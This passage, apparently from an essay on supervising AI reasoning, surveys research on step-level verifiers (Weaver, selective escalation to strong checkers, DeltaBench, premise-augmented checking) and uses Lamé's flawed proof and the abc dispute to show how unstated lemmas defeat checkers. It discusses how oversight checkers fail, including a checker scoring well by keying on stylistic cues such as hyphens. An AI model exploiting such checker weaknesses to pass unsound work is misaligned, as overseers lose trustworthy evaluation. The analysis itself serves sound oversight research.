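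The training data came from a larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which wrote checks of solutions in PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels. Khalifa and colleagues kept a check only if it had the right format, wasn't too long, and gave every step the same label as the human labeler. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which used about 8,000 human labels, and trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to imitate these checks. Training the largest model took 4.5 hours on one graphics processor.

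On ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter version scored up to 8 F1 points higher than an ordinary process reward model trained from the same base model on 712,000 human labels. It also did better outside mathematics when each checker helped choose among solutions, by 8% on a set of science questions and 4.5% on programming problems.

The smallest model gained the most from training, over 70 F1 points on the hardest parts of ProcessBench. A thousand examples can hardly teach a model that much mathematics, and the share of unusable outputs also fell sharply, so much of the gain probably came from learning to examine the steps in order and finish with a verdict. Here too the competence came from outside the model, from the larger model's checks and the human labels used to filter them. The filter compared only the labels, so a check with bad reasoning could pass if its labels were right.

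### From easy problems to hard ones

People can supply labels like these only for problems they understand. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a checker trained on easier problems would still work on harder ones. They trained step checkers on human labels for levels 1 to 3 of the MATH problem set, which has five levels of difficulty, then had them judge solutions to levels 4 and 5. This imitates a future in which people can label school problems but not research problems.

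The checkers carried over to some extent. Sun and colleagues sampled many solutions per problem and weighted each answer's vote by the checker's score. This beat a plain majority vote, by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones. Even a checker with 7 billion parameters improved the choices of a generator with 34 billion.

Using the checker to train a generator produced smaller gains. These figures are for 7-billion-parameter generators first trained on solutions from PRM800K.

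| Training | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Then rewards for right answers to easy problems | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Then the same rewards plus the step checker's scores, on all problems | 45.4% | 14.9% |

The checker added 0.8 points on hard problems beyond the gain from rewards on easy ones, or about two more problems in the test set. The experiment with a second dataset gave a similar result, 16.0% compared with 15.3%. These models are now old and were weak even then, so we can't infer much from the small gains about what a good checker could do today. The idea was to let people supervise problems they can't judge themselves, and these results are only weak evidence that it works.

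Mahdavi and colleagues later tried something similar with proofs. They trained the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on human-graded proofs, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the grade, and tested it on the harder proofs in ProofArena. They also had it judge equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to 19 difficult problems with numerical answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
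| Harder proofs: share of accepted proofs that are correct | 23% | 54% |
| Harder proofs: share of correct proofs accepted | 100% | 95% |
| Numerical problems: share of accepted solutions with the right answer | 60% | 63% |
| Numerical problems: share of solutions with the right answer accepted | 67% | 17% |

Training seems to have worked very well on proofs, but on numerical problems it made the checker much stricter and hardly better at telling right from wrong. Some of its rejections may have been fair, because bad reasoning can end in a right answer. But if the checker had become much better at spotting errors, the solutions it accepted should also have been correct more often. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognise stylistic signs of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, more than to follow the mathematics.

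They had reason to worry that a checker could rely on style. On the test portion of the collection they trained on, a simple rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule answers "correct" only if the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle" and the proof contains a row of three hyphens. It works because models often fail at geometry, and some of the best models use hyphens to separate the parts of a proof. Gemini wrote most of the correct proofs in ProofArena, so a checker could score better there by recognising Gemini's style. This could also have affected the results of Naik and colleagues on that set.

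### Pooling weak checkers

Another way to strengthen a weak checker is to combine it with others. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combines 33 reward models and language models in a system called Weaver. Bad checkers can outweigh good ones in a plain average, so Weaver gives more weight to the more accurate checkers, which it has to identify with very few labelled answers.

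It does this by looking at how often checkers agree. In a simplified version, half of the answers are correct, and each checker is right equally often about correct and wrong ones. Let aᵢ be the share of answers that checker i judges correctly, and let eᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, which is 0 for a checker that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If the checkers make their errors independently, the rate at which checkers i and j agree satisfies

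2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = eᵢeⱼ

Suppose that checkers A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 62%, and B and C on 59%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.24 and 0.18. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives e² for checker A, which is 0.64. So e is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for B and 65% for C. We didn't have to mark any answers, but we did have to know that half were correct and assume that the checkers do better than chance.

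These accuracies determine the weights. A vote from A multiplies or divides the odds that an answer is correct by 0.9/0.1, or 9. For B the factor is 4, and for C it is about 1.9. If A accepts an answer and the other two reject it, the odds are 9/(4 × 1.9), or about 1.2 to 1 in favour, so A's vote narrowly outweighs the other two. Weaver uses a more general version that estimates separate rates for correct and wrong answers. It needs labels for about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate what share of answers are correct.

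Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| How the system chose an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Took the first answer | 68.4% |
| Averaged the scores of ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Took the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice whenever a right answer existed | 91.9% |

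Weaver closed almost four-fifths of the gap between picking the most common answer and picking perfectly. But its "weak" checkers were imperfect, not necessarily weaker than the generator, since some had as many parameters as the model they were checking. Weaver also chose among 100 answers, which is easier than deciding whether one solution is sound, and nobody tested it on individual steps. It did poorly on a harder set of competition problems where few of the answers were right.

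The main weakness for oversight is the assumption that checkers make errors independently. If two checkers miss the same kind of error, they will agree more often, and the calculation will count that agreement as accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional checker helped less, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard examples. The same problem would arise with a strong generator whose mistakes look convincing to every checker.

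Pooling has worked less well for proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues found that averaging several checkers' scores generally did no better than using the best one. Grayzel got much the same result from a majority vote of three cheap models. Requiring all three to accept a proof reduced false acceptance, but human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three accepted, even though the checkers had a reference solution.

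### Sending only the doubtful cases to a stronger checker

If a strong checker takes too many resources to use on every response, a weak one can handle the clear cases. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, worked out which cases to send on. The weak checker gives each response a score between 0 and 1. If these scores are calibrated, so that 70% of the responses scoring 0.7 are correct, the best rule has two thresholds. It rejects responses below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the strong checker.

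The thresholds follow from the costs. Suppose a strong check costs 1 unit, a false acceptance 10 and a false rejection 5. For a response with score w, the expected cost is

- 10(1 − w) if the system accepts it;
- 5w if the system rejects it;
- 1 if the system sends it on.

Accepting is cheapest when w is above 0.9, and rejecting is cheapest when w is below 0.2. The method saves money only if many scores fall outside the range from 0.2 to 0.9. A checker that gave every response a score of 0.5 on a set where half were correct would save nothing, even though it would be perfectly calibrated.

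Real scores may not be calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also built a version that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. It sends a few randomly chosen clear cases to the strong checker, because otherwise it could not detect the weak checker's errors on those cases.

They tested it on small Sudoku puzzles, where GPT-4o mini placed one digit at a time and DeepSeek's chat model scored each placement. Sending every step to the strong checker solved 44.2% of puzzles and took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The selective method solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, 46% fewer. Using only the weak checker solved 33.6%.

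The savings were smaller on difficult mathematics, where the system judged whole solutions. On the hardest level of MATH, the selective method reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% at 2.8. The weak checker's scores were less decisive there and overlapped more between correct and incorrect solutions. A supervisor would therefore need a strong checker most often on the problems where strong checkers are hardest to find.

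In both tests, the strong checker already had the answer. For Sudoku, a program compared each digit with the puzzle's only solution, and for MATH, GPT-4o compared the final answer with the known one. The method can reduce how much an expert has to check, but it still needs an expert who can judge the cases that the weak checker can't. It also controls the error rate only on average over all responses. Even a low rate of false acceptance can leave errors in most long solutions when the generator is often wrong.

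## Steps that rest on unstated lemmas

A checker that sees only the problem and the earlier steps may lack something it needs to judge the next one. Suppose a proof has reached A and continues "so B", but B follows only with the help of a lemma L (a smaller result on the way to a larger one) that the writer has neither stated nor proved. This is a gap. Before passing the step, the checker has to

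1. guess which L would take the reader from A to B;
2. establish that L is true, by proving it or finding it in a reliable source;
3. confirm that the objects in the proof meet L's conditions.

The writer may have done all of this and left it out to save space, or may have done none of it and written B because it seemed obvious. In the second case, checking the step takes more mathematics than writing it did.

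A useful standard has to restrict the lemma L that connects A to B, for example to results that readers of the proof already know or could quickly prove. Without a restriction, any step to a true B would pass, because the lemma "if A, then B" is true whenever B is. "1 + 1 = 2, so there are infinitely many primes" would then be a good step. The definition of h doesn't specify a restriction, since it refers only to whether an inference is "legitimate".

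### The same step in two number systems

The following step is correct in the integers: "u and v have no common factor and their product is a square, so each of them is plus or minus a square." For example, 4 × 9 = 36 = 6², and both 4 and 9 are squares.

The unstated lemma is unique factorization, which says that an integer breaks into primes in only one way, apart from order and signs. With its help, the checker can fill the gap as follows. (The case where the product is 0 is easy, because one number is then 0 and the other is 1 or −1.)

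1. Write uv = w². If a prime p appears e times in w, it appears 2e times in w².
2. Factorization is unique, so p also appears 2e times in u and v taken together.
3. Since u and v have no common factor, all 2e copies of p belong to the same one of them.
4. Every prime in u therefore appears an even number of times, and the same holds for v. Each is plus or minus a square.

Now take the numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. We can add, subtract and multiply them and always get another number of the same form. Among them,

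(2 + √−5)(2 − √−5) = 4 − (−5) = 9 = 3²

so the product is a square. The checker has two more things to settle.

The factors 2 + √−5 and 2 − √−5 share no divisors except 1 and −1. Any common divisor also divides their sum, 4, and their product, 9, so it divides 9 − 2 × 4 = 1. To find the divisors of 1, define the norm of a + b√−5, where a and b are integers, as a² + 5b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so a divisor of 1 must have norm 1. Then a² + 5b² = 1, so b = 0 and a = ±1.

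*Is either factor plus or minus a square?* Squaring gives

(a + b√−5)² = (a² − 5b²) + 2ab√−5

and the coefficient of √−5 is even. In 2 + √−5 and 2 − √−5 that coefficient is 1 and −1, and changing the sign of the whole number leaves it odd. Neither factor is plus or minus a square.

The premises of the step hold, but its conclusion is false. Unique factorization fails here, because 9 factors in two different ways, as 3 × 3 and as (2 + √−5)(2 − √−5). None of these factors can be broken down further, since each has norm 9, so a proper divisor would need norm 3, and a² + 5b² never equals 3.

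The sentence is identical in the two systems, so a checker who judged it by its wording would give the same verdict both times. A checker who thinks to look for a counterexample can find one without much difficulty. Multiplying a + √−5 by a − √−5 gives a² + 5, which is 6 for a = 1 and 9 for a = 2. But the checker first has to suspect that the step depends on a property of the integers.

### Lamé's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

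In 1847 an eminent mathematician made this mistake in public. On 1 March, Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy of Sciences that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For an odd prime n, he used a complex number r, other than 1, whose nth power is 1, and factored the left side:

xⁿ + yⁿ = (x + y)(x + ry)(x + r²y) … (x + rⁿ⁻¹y)

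If there is a solution, this product equals zⁿ. Lamé argued that when the factors share no common factor, each must be an nth power. He planned to use this to construct an endless series of smaller and smaller solutions, which is impossible for positive whole numbers. His step from the product to its factors is the same as the earlier one about squares, with nth powers in place of squares and numbers built from r in place of integers.

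Joseph Liouville spoke after Lamé and objected that the step required unique factorization for these new numbers, which Lamé had not proved. Augustin-Louis Cauchy was more hopeful and spent weeks trying to prove it. In May, Liouville read the Academy a letter from Ernst Kummer, who had already shown in an 1844 paper that unique factorization sometimes fails for such numbers. The first prime exponent for which it fails is 23, so a checker who tested the lemma on the odd primes in order would have found it true for the first seven.

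Liouville did not need to know whether the lemma was true, only to recognise that the familiar version of the step depends on one and ask for a proof. He could therefore fail the step that afternoon if a step label means "justified". If it means "valid", nobody in the room could have labelled the step with confidence, because that took Kummer's discovery. Even judging whether the step was justified required knowing why it works for integers, and Lamé had missed the need for a lemma although he was certainly able to do mathematics of this kind.

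Refuting the lemma left open what could be saved. Kummer introduced ideal numbers, extra factors that restore unique factorization, and Richard Dedekind later extended the idea to systems such as the numbers a + b√−5. In that system, 3 is the product pq of two ideal primes, 2 + √−5 is p², and 2 − √−5 is q². Both factorizations of 9 are then p²q², grouped differently. The factors 2 + √−5 and 2 − √−5 are squares after all, but of ideal numbers that cannot themselves be written as a + b√−5.

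In this system the square of an ideal number is always an ordinary number, but its cube is ordinary only if the ideal number itself is. The step therefore fails for squares but holds for cubes. If two ordinary numbers have no common factor, even an ideal one, and their product is a cube, then each is a cube. A checker who rejected both versions because unique factorization fails here would be wrong about cubes. Kummer used similar reasoning to prove Fermat's claim for many prime exponents, including every odd prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. His proof covers the exponent 23, even though Lamé's lemma is false for it.

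### Fault or appeal to the reader

Most gaps in proofs are there on purpose. Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, distinguished three kinds:

- an inferential gap, where the argument that the writer has in mind does not establish the claim;
- an enthymematic gap, where the writer has the missing steps in mind but leaves them off the page;
- an untraversed gap, where the writer has never worked through the missing steps and expects them to be fine.

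A checker usually can't tell these three kinds of gap apart, because they differ in what the writer knew. "So each is an nth power" could be any of them. Lamé seems to have left an untraversed gap that turned out to be an inferential one.

Mathematicians tolerate some gaps in proofs and object to others. For *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and found that their refereeing limits how many gaps of certain intentional kinds are published. Referees usually know the subject, so this safeguard depends on competent checkers.

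The "standard view" of rigour is a common account of when a gap in a proof is acceptable. On this view, a proof is rigorous if a trained reader could, by routine work, turn it into a formal derivation, in which every inference follows an explicit rule. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, describes the view as almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians, though philosophers have criticised it heavily. He concludes that it survives the criticisms better than it might seem to, but that it depends on an account of how mathematicians judge proofs, which evidence about their practice could challenge.

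*On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* discusses Jeremy Avigad's defence of the standard view, in which he considers how mathematicians can write rigorous informal proofs when the corresponding formal derivations are so long. Even rare errors add up over that many inferences, so if published mathematics is as reliable as mathematicians think, readers can't be checking it one formal inference at a time.

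Larvor (2011), in *How to think about informal proofs*, holds that, contrary to the standard view, informal proofs depend on their content as well as their logical form. The step about squares illustrates this, since the same words make a sound argument about integers and an unsound one about numbers of the form a + b√−5. A defender of the standard view could answer that the words stand for a different derivation in each case, and that in the second case no such derivation exists. On either view, a checker needs to know about the numbers involved to judge the step.

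It seems best to treat a gap as a fault only relative to a reader. Leaving unique factorization of the integers unstated is a courtesy in a paper for number theorists. The gap in Lamé's lecture was a fault, because no listener could have supplied a true lemma that justified the step. But this standard suits oversight badly, since the supervisor may be weaker than the reader the writer had in mind. Such a supervisor could accept gaps on trust, which would let Lamé's step through, or reject them all, which would rule out most published mathematics. A supervisor who fills the gaps unaided may invent a wrong argument. The remaining option, Liouville's, is to make the writer state the lemma and defend it.

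### Corollary 3.12

That option works if the two sides can agree on what the missing lemma is and whether the writer has supplied it. In the dispute over the abc conjecture, leading mathematicians have disagreed about both for years.

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9 these primes are 2 and 3, so the product is 6, which is smaller than c. The conjecture says, roughly, that c is very rarely much larger than the product. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof based on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had developed alone over about 20 years. According to Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern*, he wrote pages of cryptic definitions, followed by terse proofs in which he asserted that the results follow from the definitions.

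For years most readers could neither accept the proof nor find an error in it. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) quotes two number theorists on the situation in December 2017. Brian Conrad said that only people close to Mochizuki would vouch for the proof, and Frank Calegari said that mathematicians were reluctant to call it wrong because they couldn't point to a definite error.

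In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that there is no proof, and that small changes would not rescue the strategy. They objected to reasoning near the end of the proof of Corollary 3.12, in the third of Mochizuki's four papers.

Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives an outline from which a non-specialist can get a rough idea of what is at stake. The theory joins two copies of a number system by a link that behaves like raising to the Nth power. This respects multiplication, since (xy)ᴺ = xᴺyᴺ, but not addition, so the copies agree about how to multiply and disagree about how to add. The link multiplies a measure of size called the height, h, by N. Mochizuki claims that the theory lets him compare the two copies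 and show that the height has nevertheless stayed the same, apart from a small error E. If so,

Nh ≤ h + E, and therefore h ≤ E/(N − 1).

That limits the height, which is what he needs for the abc conjecture. With N = 101 and E = 50, for example, h could be at most 0.5. But if the comparison required an error as large as 100h, the first inequality would hold for every h and so wouldn't limit it.

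The comparison makes sense only if the copies are different structures. According to Spektrum, Mochizuki replies that Scholze and Stix reach false conclusions because they treat distinct objects as equal. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, writes that the proof requires many such structures and that Mochizuki's definitions do not show that even two exist. He says Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly argued that many such structures cannot exist. If Joshi has described the dispute correctly, the unstated lemma is that there are several different structures of this kind, which Mochizuki takes as established.

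None of them lacks ability in the ordinary sense. Scholze has a Fields Medal, and Mochizuki invented the theory. Peer review did not settle the matter. A journal published the proof in 2021, but Mochizuki was its chief editor, and Scholze told *Nature* that his judgement had not changed (quoted in *Latest on abc*). Reciprocity Project's *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* is by someone who visited Mochizuki several times, studied the theory for a few years and came to agree with the basic criticisms. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most of the field still regards the conjecture as open and the theory as flawed.

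The sceptics seem to have the better case on whether the corollary has been justified. A writer should give readers an argument they can follow, and expert readers who made a serious effort have not found one. It is harder for an outsider to say whether the corollary is false or cannot be repaired.

Both sides of the argument may eventually have to submit to a computer check. Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people write proofs in a formal language and a small program called the kernel checks that no gaps remain. In April 2026, Mochizuki reported that his group had written skeletal Lean code for the end of the disputed passage, which runs from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, but that the code was not ready for public release. The group divided the passage by inserting an intermediate result, "Theorem 3.11.5", which does not appear in the original papers. The code covers the part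 from that result to the corollary.

Mochizuki maintains that the logic here is simple and that critics have misread it. He values Lean more as a record that nobody can misinterpret than as a test of whether he is right. He describes deriving the corollary from Theorem 3.11 as the first of five stages, and says his group is early in it. Proving the theorem is the second stage, so finishing the first would show only that the corollary follows if the theorem is true.

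In March 2026, researchers from ZEN University in Japan, Utrecht University and the University of Alberta announced a separate effort, Project LANA, which would try to verify IUT by computer (ZEN University, *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA*, 2026). Their interim report on 17 July covered their current evaluation of the theory, its relation to the Scholze–Stix report and the issues that remained (ZEN University, *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory*, 2026), so the verification was still unfinished.

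### Making each step declare what it uses

An AI checker can apply Liouville's demand to every step without a formal language. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had GPT-5.4 rewrite each step of a proof in more detail and sort everything the step relies on into three lists:

- local context, meaning assumptions and results from the proof itself that still apply at that point;
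- outside knowledge, meaning non-trivial results from elsewhere;
- background, meaning routine facts such as the rules of arithmetic.

Sun illustrates the lists with the usual proof that √2 is irrational, which starts from the assumption that √2 = a/b. One step is "a² is even, so a is even". Its local context is that a² is even and that a is an integer, though the step doesn't mention that a is an integer. The outside knowledge is that any integer with an even square is even. A later step substitutes a = 2k into 2b² = a² and needs no outside knowledge.

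An unstated lemma should appear in the second list. The model can mark a step as verified only if every item on that list has a proof or a precise source, together with a note on why it applies. It can mark a step as flawed only if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it must then re-examine that objection. All other steps stay open. If five consecutive attempts bring no progress, the system rejects the proof. The instructions also forbid the model to replace the writer's inference with a different argument, which rules out both the trivial lemma "if A, then B" and a helpful repair.

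One proof in the test contains an error much like Lamé's. It concerns the Euler characteristic, which for a shape made of finitely many pieces is the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, and so on. If a shape X covers a shape Y exactly twice, each piece of Y lies under two pieces of X, so the characteristic of X is double that of Y. The proof applies the doubling rule to a version of the characteristic for shapes with infinitely many pieces, where the rule can fail. It already had the correct relation

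2χ(Y) = χ(X) + L

where χ is the characteristic and L here is another number, which the proof had shown to be 1 or −1. Adding the false rule χ(X) = 2χ(Y) gives L = 0, and the proof presents this as the contradiction it was looking for. The algebra is trivial, and a checker who accepts the rule has no reason to object. Three simpler methods of checking all accepted this proof.

The test set is 21 AI-written proofs for problems from FirstProof, a challenge based on research mathematics. Experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. Sun ran each method three times and averaged the counts, crediting a rejection only if the method also located the fault. The last column is calculated from the counts.

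| How GPT-5.4 checked the proof | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, ordinary prompt | 8.33 | 7.67 | 76% |
| Whole proof, strict prompt, run as an agent | 7.33 | 8 | 73% |
| Sentence by sentence, without the lists | 9 | 9 | 86% |
| Step by step, with the lists | 8 | 10 | 86% |

The step method was the only one that never accepted an invalid proof. But it accepted one fewer valid proof than plain sentence-by-sentence reading, and both methods judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. Most of the improvement over the whole-proof judges therefore came from reading in small pieces, and the lists may have only made the judging stricter.

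All three of its false rejections involved conventions that specialists leave unstated. Two proofs divided by diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated condition allows these entries to be zero, but specialists take them to be positive. The third proof assumed that a certain kind of group is "linear", which is customary in that area but not true in general. When Sun supplied this assumption and an outline of the reference solution, the method accepted the proof. The proofs left these gaps for a competent reader to fill, and the model failed to fill them.

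The correct rejections also call for some caution. Sun took the invalid proof about coverings, cut it down to its first argument, added the missing convention and ran the checker ten more times. The checker rejected the argument nine times, explaining that the doubling rule contradicted something established earlier. Sun notes that this is a poor reason, because the argument is a proof by contradiction and is supposed to reach a contradiction.

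This set is too small to establish much. A checker that missed a quarter of all invalid proofs would still catch ten out of ten about once in 18 tries. The step method and the strict whole-proof judge differ on only two of the invalid proofs, and if the methods were equally good, both differences would favour the step method a quarter of the time. Repeating the runs three times measures the model's consistency on these proofs but adds no new ones. Sun also selected proofs with clear expert verdicts, which excludes disputes like the one between Mochizuki and his critics.

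The problems and many of the solutions were also public. Sun discarded runs in which the model had visibly come across FirstProof material, but could not rule out that the model had seen some in training. When Sun simply asked a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find any flaws or non-trivial gaps, it judged all 21 proofs correctly in a single attempt. Sun suspects Gemini had learned from published discussions of the problems. That may be right, but the result leaves open whether the three lists were necessary.

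A more informative test would use matched pairs of unpublished proofs, with the same step appearing once where its lemma holds and once where it fails. For example, a step about squares could rest on a lemma that holds in the integers but fails among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. A checker that relied only on the wording would accept both or reject both, so it would score 50%.

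## Steps whose validity depends on distant context

Unlike an unstated lemma, the information that decides whether a step is sound is sometimes on the page, but so far back that the checker overlooks it. A well-known "proof" that 2 = 1 shows the problem in seven lines.

1. Let a and b be equal numbers, neither of them 0, so a = b.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
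4. Factor both sides: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
5. Cancel (a − b): a + b = b.
6. Since a = b, this gives 2b = b.
7. Divide by b: 2 = 1.

Line 5 is wrong because it divides both sides by a − b, which is 0 by line 1. Lines 4 and 5 alone don't reveal the error, because the same two lines are correct in the solution to a different problem, which asks for all pairs of numbers with a² = ab and a ≠ b. There, subtracting b² from both sides and factoring gives line 4, and cancelling a − b gives line 5, so a = 0.

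A checker who knows the rule for cancelling will ask whether a − b could be 0, and here the answer is four lines up. The rule is no harder to apply in a thirty-page proof, but the checker has to find the line that answers the question and make sure it still holds.

### What a step inherits

The examples in this table are invented. Each later step is sound or unsound depending on something the writer settled earlier.

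| Inherited from | Early line | Later step | When the later step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| a definition | "Number" means positive whole number. | n is a number, so 1/n is at most 1. | The definition allows fractions. |
| a hypothesis | f is continuous from 0 to 1, endpoints included. | So f has a largest value there. | f may have jumps. |
| the current case | Case 2: n is odd. | So n² − 1 is a multiple of 8. | The proof has moved on to even n. |
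| a variable's scope | m is even, so write m = 2k. | n is even, so write n = 2k. Then m + n = 4k. | k already stands for half of m. |
| "without loss of generality" | Without loss of generality, x ≥ y ≥ z. | So the bound holds for all x, y and z. | Swapping two letters changes the problem. |

"Without loss of generality" introduces an assumption that is harmless when the variables are interchangeable in the problem. They are not interchangeable in x/y + y/z + z/x, which is about 3.83 when x = 3, y = 2 and z = 1, but about 4.17 when the values of y and z are swapped. A checker has to go back to the statement of the problem to judge the assumption.

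The reused variable is awkward to check for a different reason. The later step is wrong, since m = 2 and n = 4 give a sum of 6, which is not a multiple of 4. But before accepting "write n = 2k", a checker must look at all the relevant lines to confirm that nothing still in force uses k.

### A few lines or all of them

A checker that sees only the last few lines has to guess whether the unseen conditions are favourable. It passes line 5 in both problems above if it assumes they are, and fails it in both if it assumes they aren't.

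The function h avoids this by taking every earlier step as input, but checking step t then means reading t steps. Checking a whole solution of T steps therefore takes T(T + 1)/2 readings, which is 136 for 16 steps and 20,100 for 200. A person who remembers the earlier steps, or a program that stores its work on them, can avoid much of the rereading, but still has to identify which of the 199 earlier steps the last step of the longer solution depends on.

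In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well models find errors in long solutions. Their test, DeltaBench, has 1,236 solutions that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote to problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The solutions average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246. They contain too many short steps to label one by one, so GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections, 16 per solution on average. Annotators with postgraduate degrees then labelled each section. A checker had to find every faulty section, not only the first.

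The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 score of 40.8. On average it found 57% of the faulty sections in a solution, and only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 27.0, below the small GPT-4o mini at 37.8. The best process reward model scored 29.2.

Language models that read the whole solution at once did clearly worse at checking solutions of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than those of 1,000 to 3,000. The performance of process reward models varied less with length, and He and colleagues attribute this to the models scoring one section at a time. Process reward models also scored lower overall, so their scores had less room to drop.

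This is weak evidence about distance itself. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions, and a longer solution has more sections where a checker can miss an error or imagine one. An experimenter could separate these effects by inserting correct but irrelevant lines between a condition and the step that violates it, for instance between lines 1 and 4 of the proof that 2 = 1. The models are also old, and current ones may do much better.

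Most checkers were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting errors of strategy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors. This may be because a checker can often spot a calculation error by reading only the line it's in, but can recognize a bad strategy only by considering the goal.

Reasoning models often reconsider what they have written and start again, so someone checking a long solution must also track which earlier claims the solution still depends on and which the model has dropped. The annotators judged 27% of the sections redundant and about 68% of the reconsiderations useless.

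### Checking a step against its premises alone

Instead of giving the checker everything, a developer can work out what each step uses and show the checker only that. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it and contains nothing superfluous. They expected this to help because irrelevant text is known to make language models worse at word problems. Their method has three stages:

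1. A model reads the solution so far and lists the premises of each step.
2. A model checks each step for mathematical errors in isolation, then checks it against its premises.
3. A program follows the links between steps. A step that is sound in itself but rests on a faulty premise gets the label "accumulation error".

In the proof that 2 = 1, line 5 contains an error of its own, and lines 6 and 7 are accumulation errors. The "accumulation error" label distinguishes such lines from those with their own errors, whereas *Hard2Verify* marks both kinds wrong.

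Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on solutions that a small Llama model wrote to school and competition problems. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. When two of the researchers reviewed a sample, they disagreed with 5 of 71 error labels. This table gives the share of steps that each of three checkers labelled correctly on problems from MATH.

| Checker | Right final answer, all earlier steps shown | Right final answer, premises shown | Wrong final answer, all earlier steps shown | Wrong final answer, premises shown |
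|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.6% | 91.8% | 50.9% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.2% | 77.9% | 55.6% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 51.0% | 46.9% | 52.2% |

All three models did better on solutions with wrong answers and worse on solutions with right ones, much as a strict prompt makes a checker reject sound proofs. GPT-4o gained far more on the wrong-answer solutions than it lost on the others, while the smallest model gained five points and lost forty.

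Removing irrelevant text may not be the main cause of the gains. In the ordinary method, the checker gave each step a single label, while in the new one it judged the mathematics and the premises separately, so it had more chances to flag an error. Much of the gain also came from the program that follows the links. On grade-school solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 48% to 55% on steps with errors of their own, but from 13% to 45% on accumulation errors.

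The method still requires a model to read the whole solution to discover that line 5 depends on line 1. On the MATH problems, Llama 3.1 70B found 97% of the premises and GPT-4o found 90%. At 90%, a model would miss 20 of the links in a proof with 200 links between steps. Solutions to school and competition problems are usually much shorter than the ones in DeltaBench, so these figures may not hold for long arguments.

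### Who makes sure that the list is complete

In deductive reasoning, a strict checker can make an incomplete list of premises fairly harmless. A conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more, so a checker that passes a step only when it follows from the declared premises can ignore everything else. Line 5 does not follow from line 4 alone, because if a and b are both 1, line 4 becomes 0 = 0, which is true, and line 5 becomes 2 = 1. A strict checker would reject the step whether or not anyone had listed line 1. In the problem where a ≠ b, leaving out that condition would cause a false rejection, which the writer could fix by adding it to the list. This gives the writer a reason to make the list complete, so nobody else has to guarantee it.

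But this depends on the checker being strict. Mukherjee and colleagues describe their second check as testing whether a step is "logically consistent" with its premises, which, if a model takes it literally, is a lower standard than whether the step follows from them. Line 5 is consistent with line 4, since both are true when a = 0. A model that has read many sound cancellations may also assume that the factor isn't 0. In either case, if line 1 is missing from the list, the checker will pass a step that it might have failed after reading the whole proof.

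Outside mathematics, even a strict checker can go wrong this way, because a new fact can overturn a conclusion that earlier facts supported. In the gentamicin example, a list of facts supporting the dose would include the patient's weight but not the failing kidneys, which the record might mention ten pages earlier. Someone has to read the whole record to find facts that count against a step.

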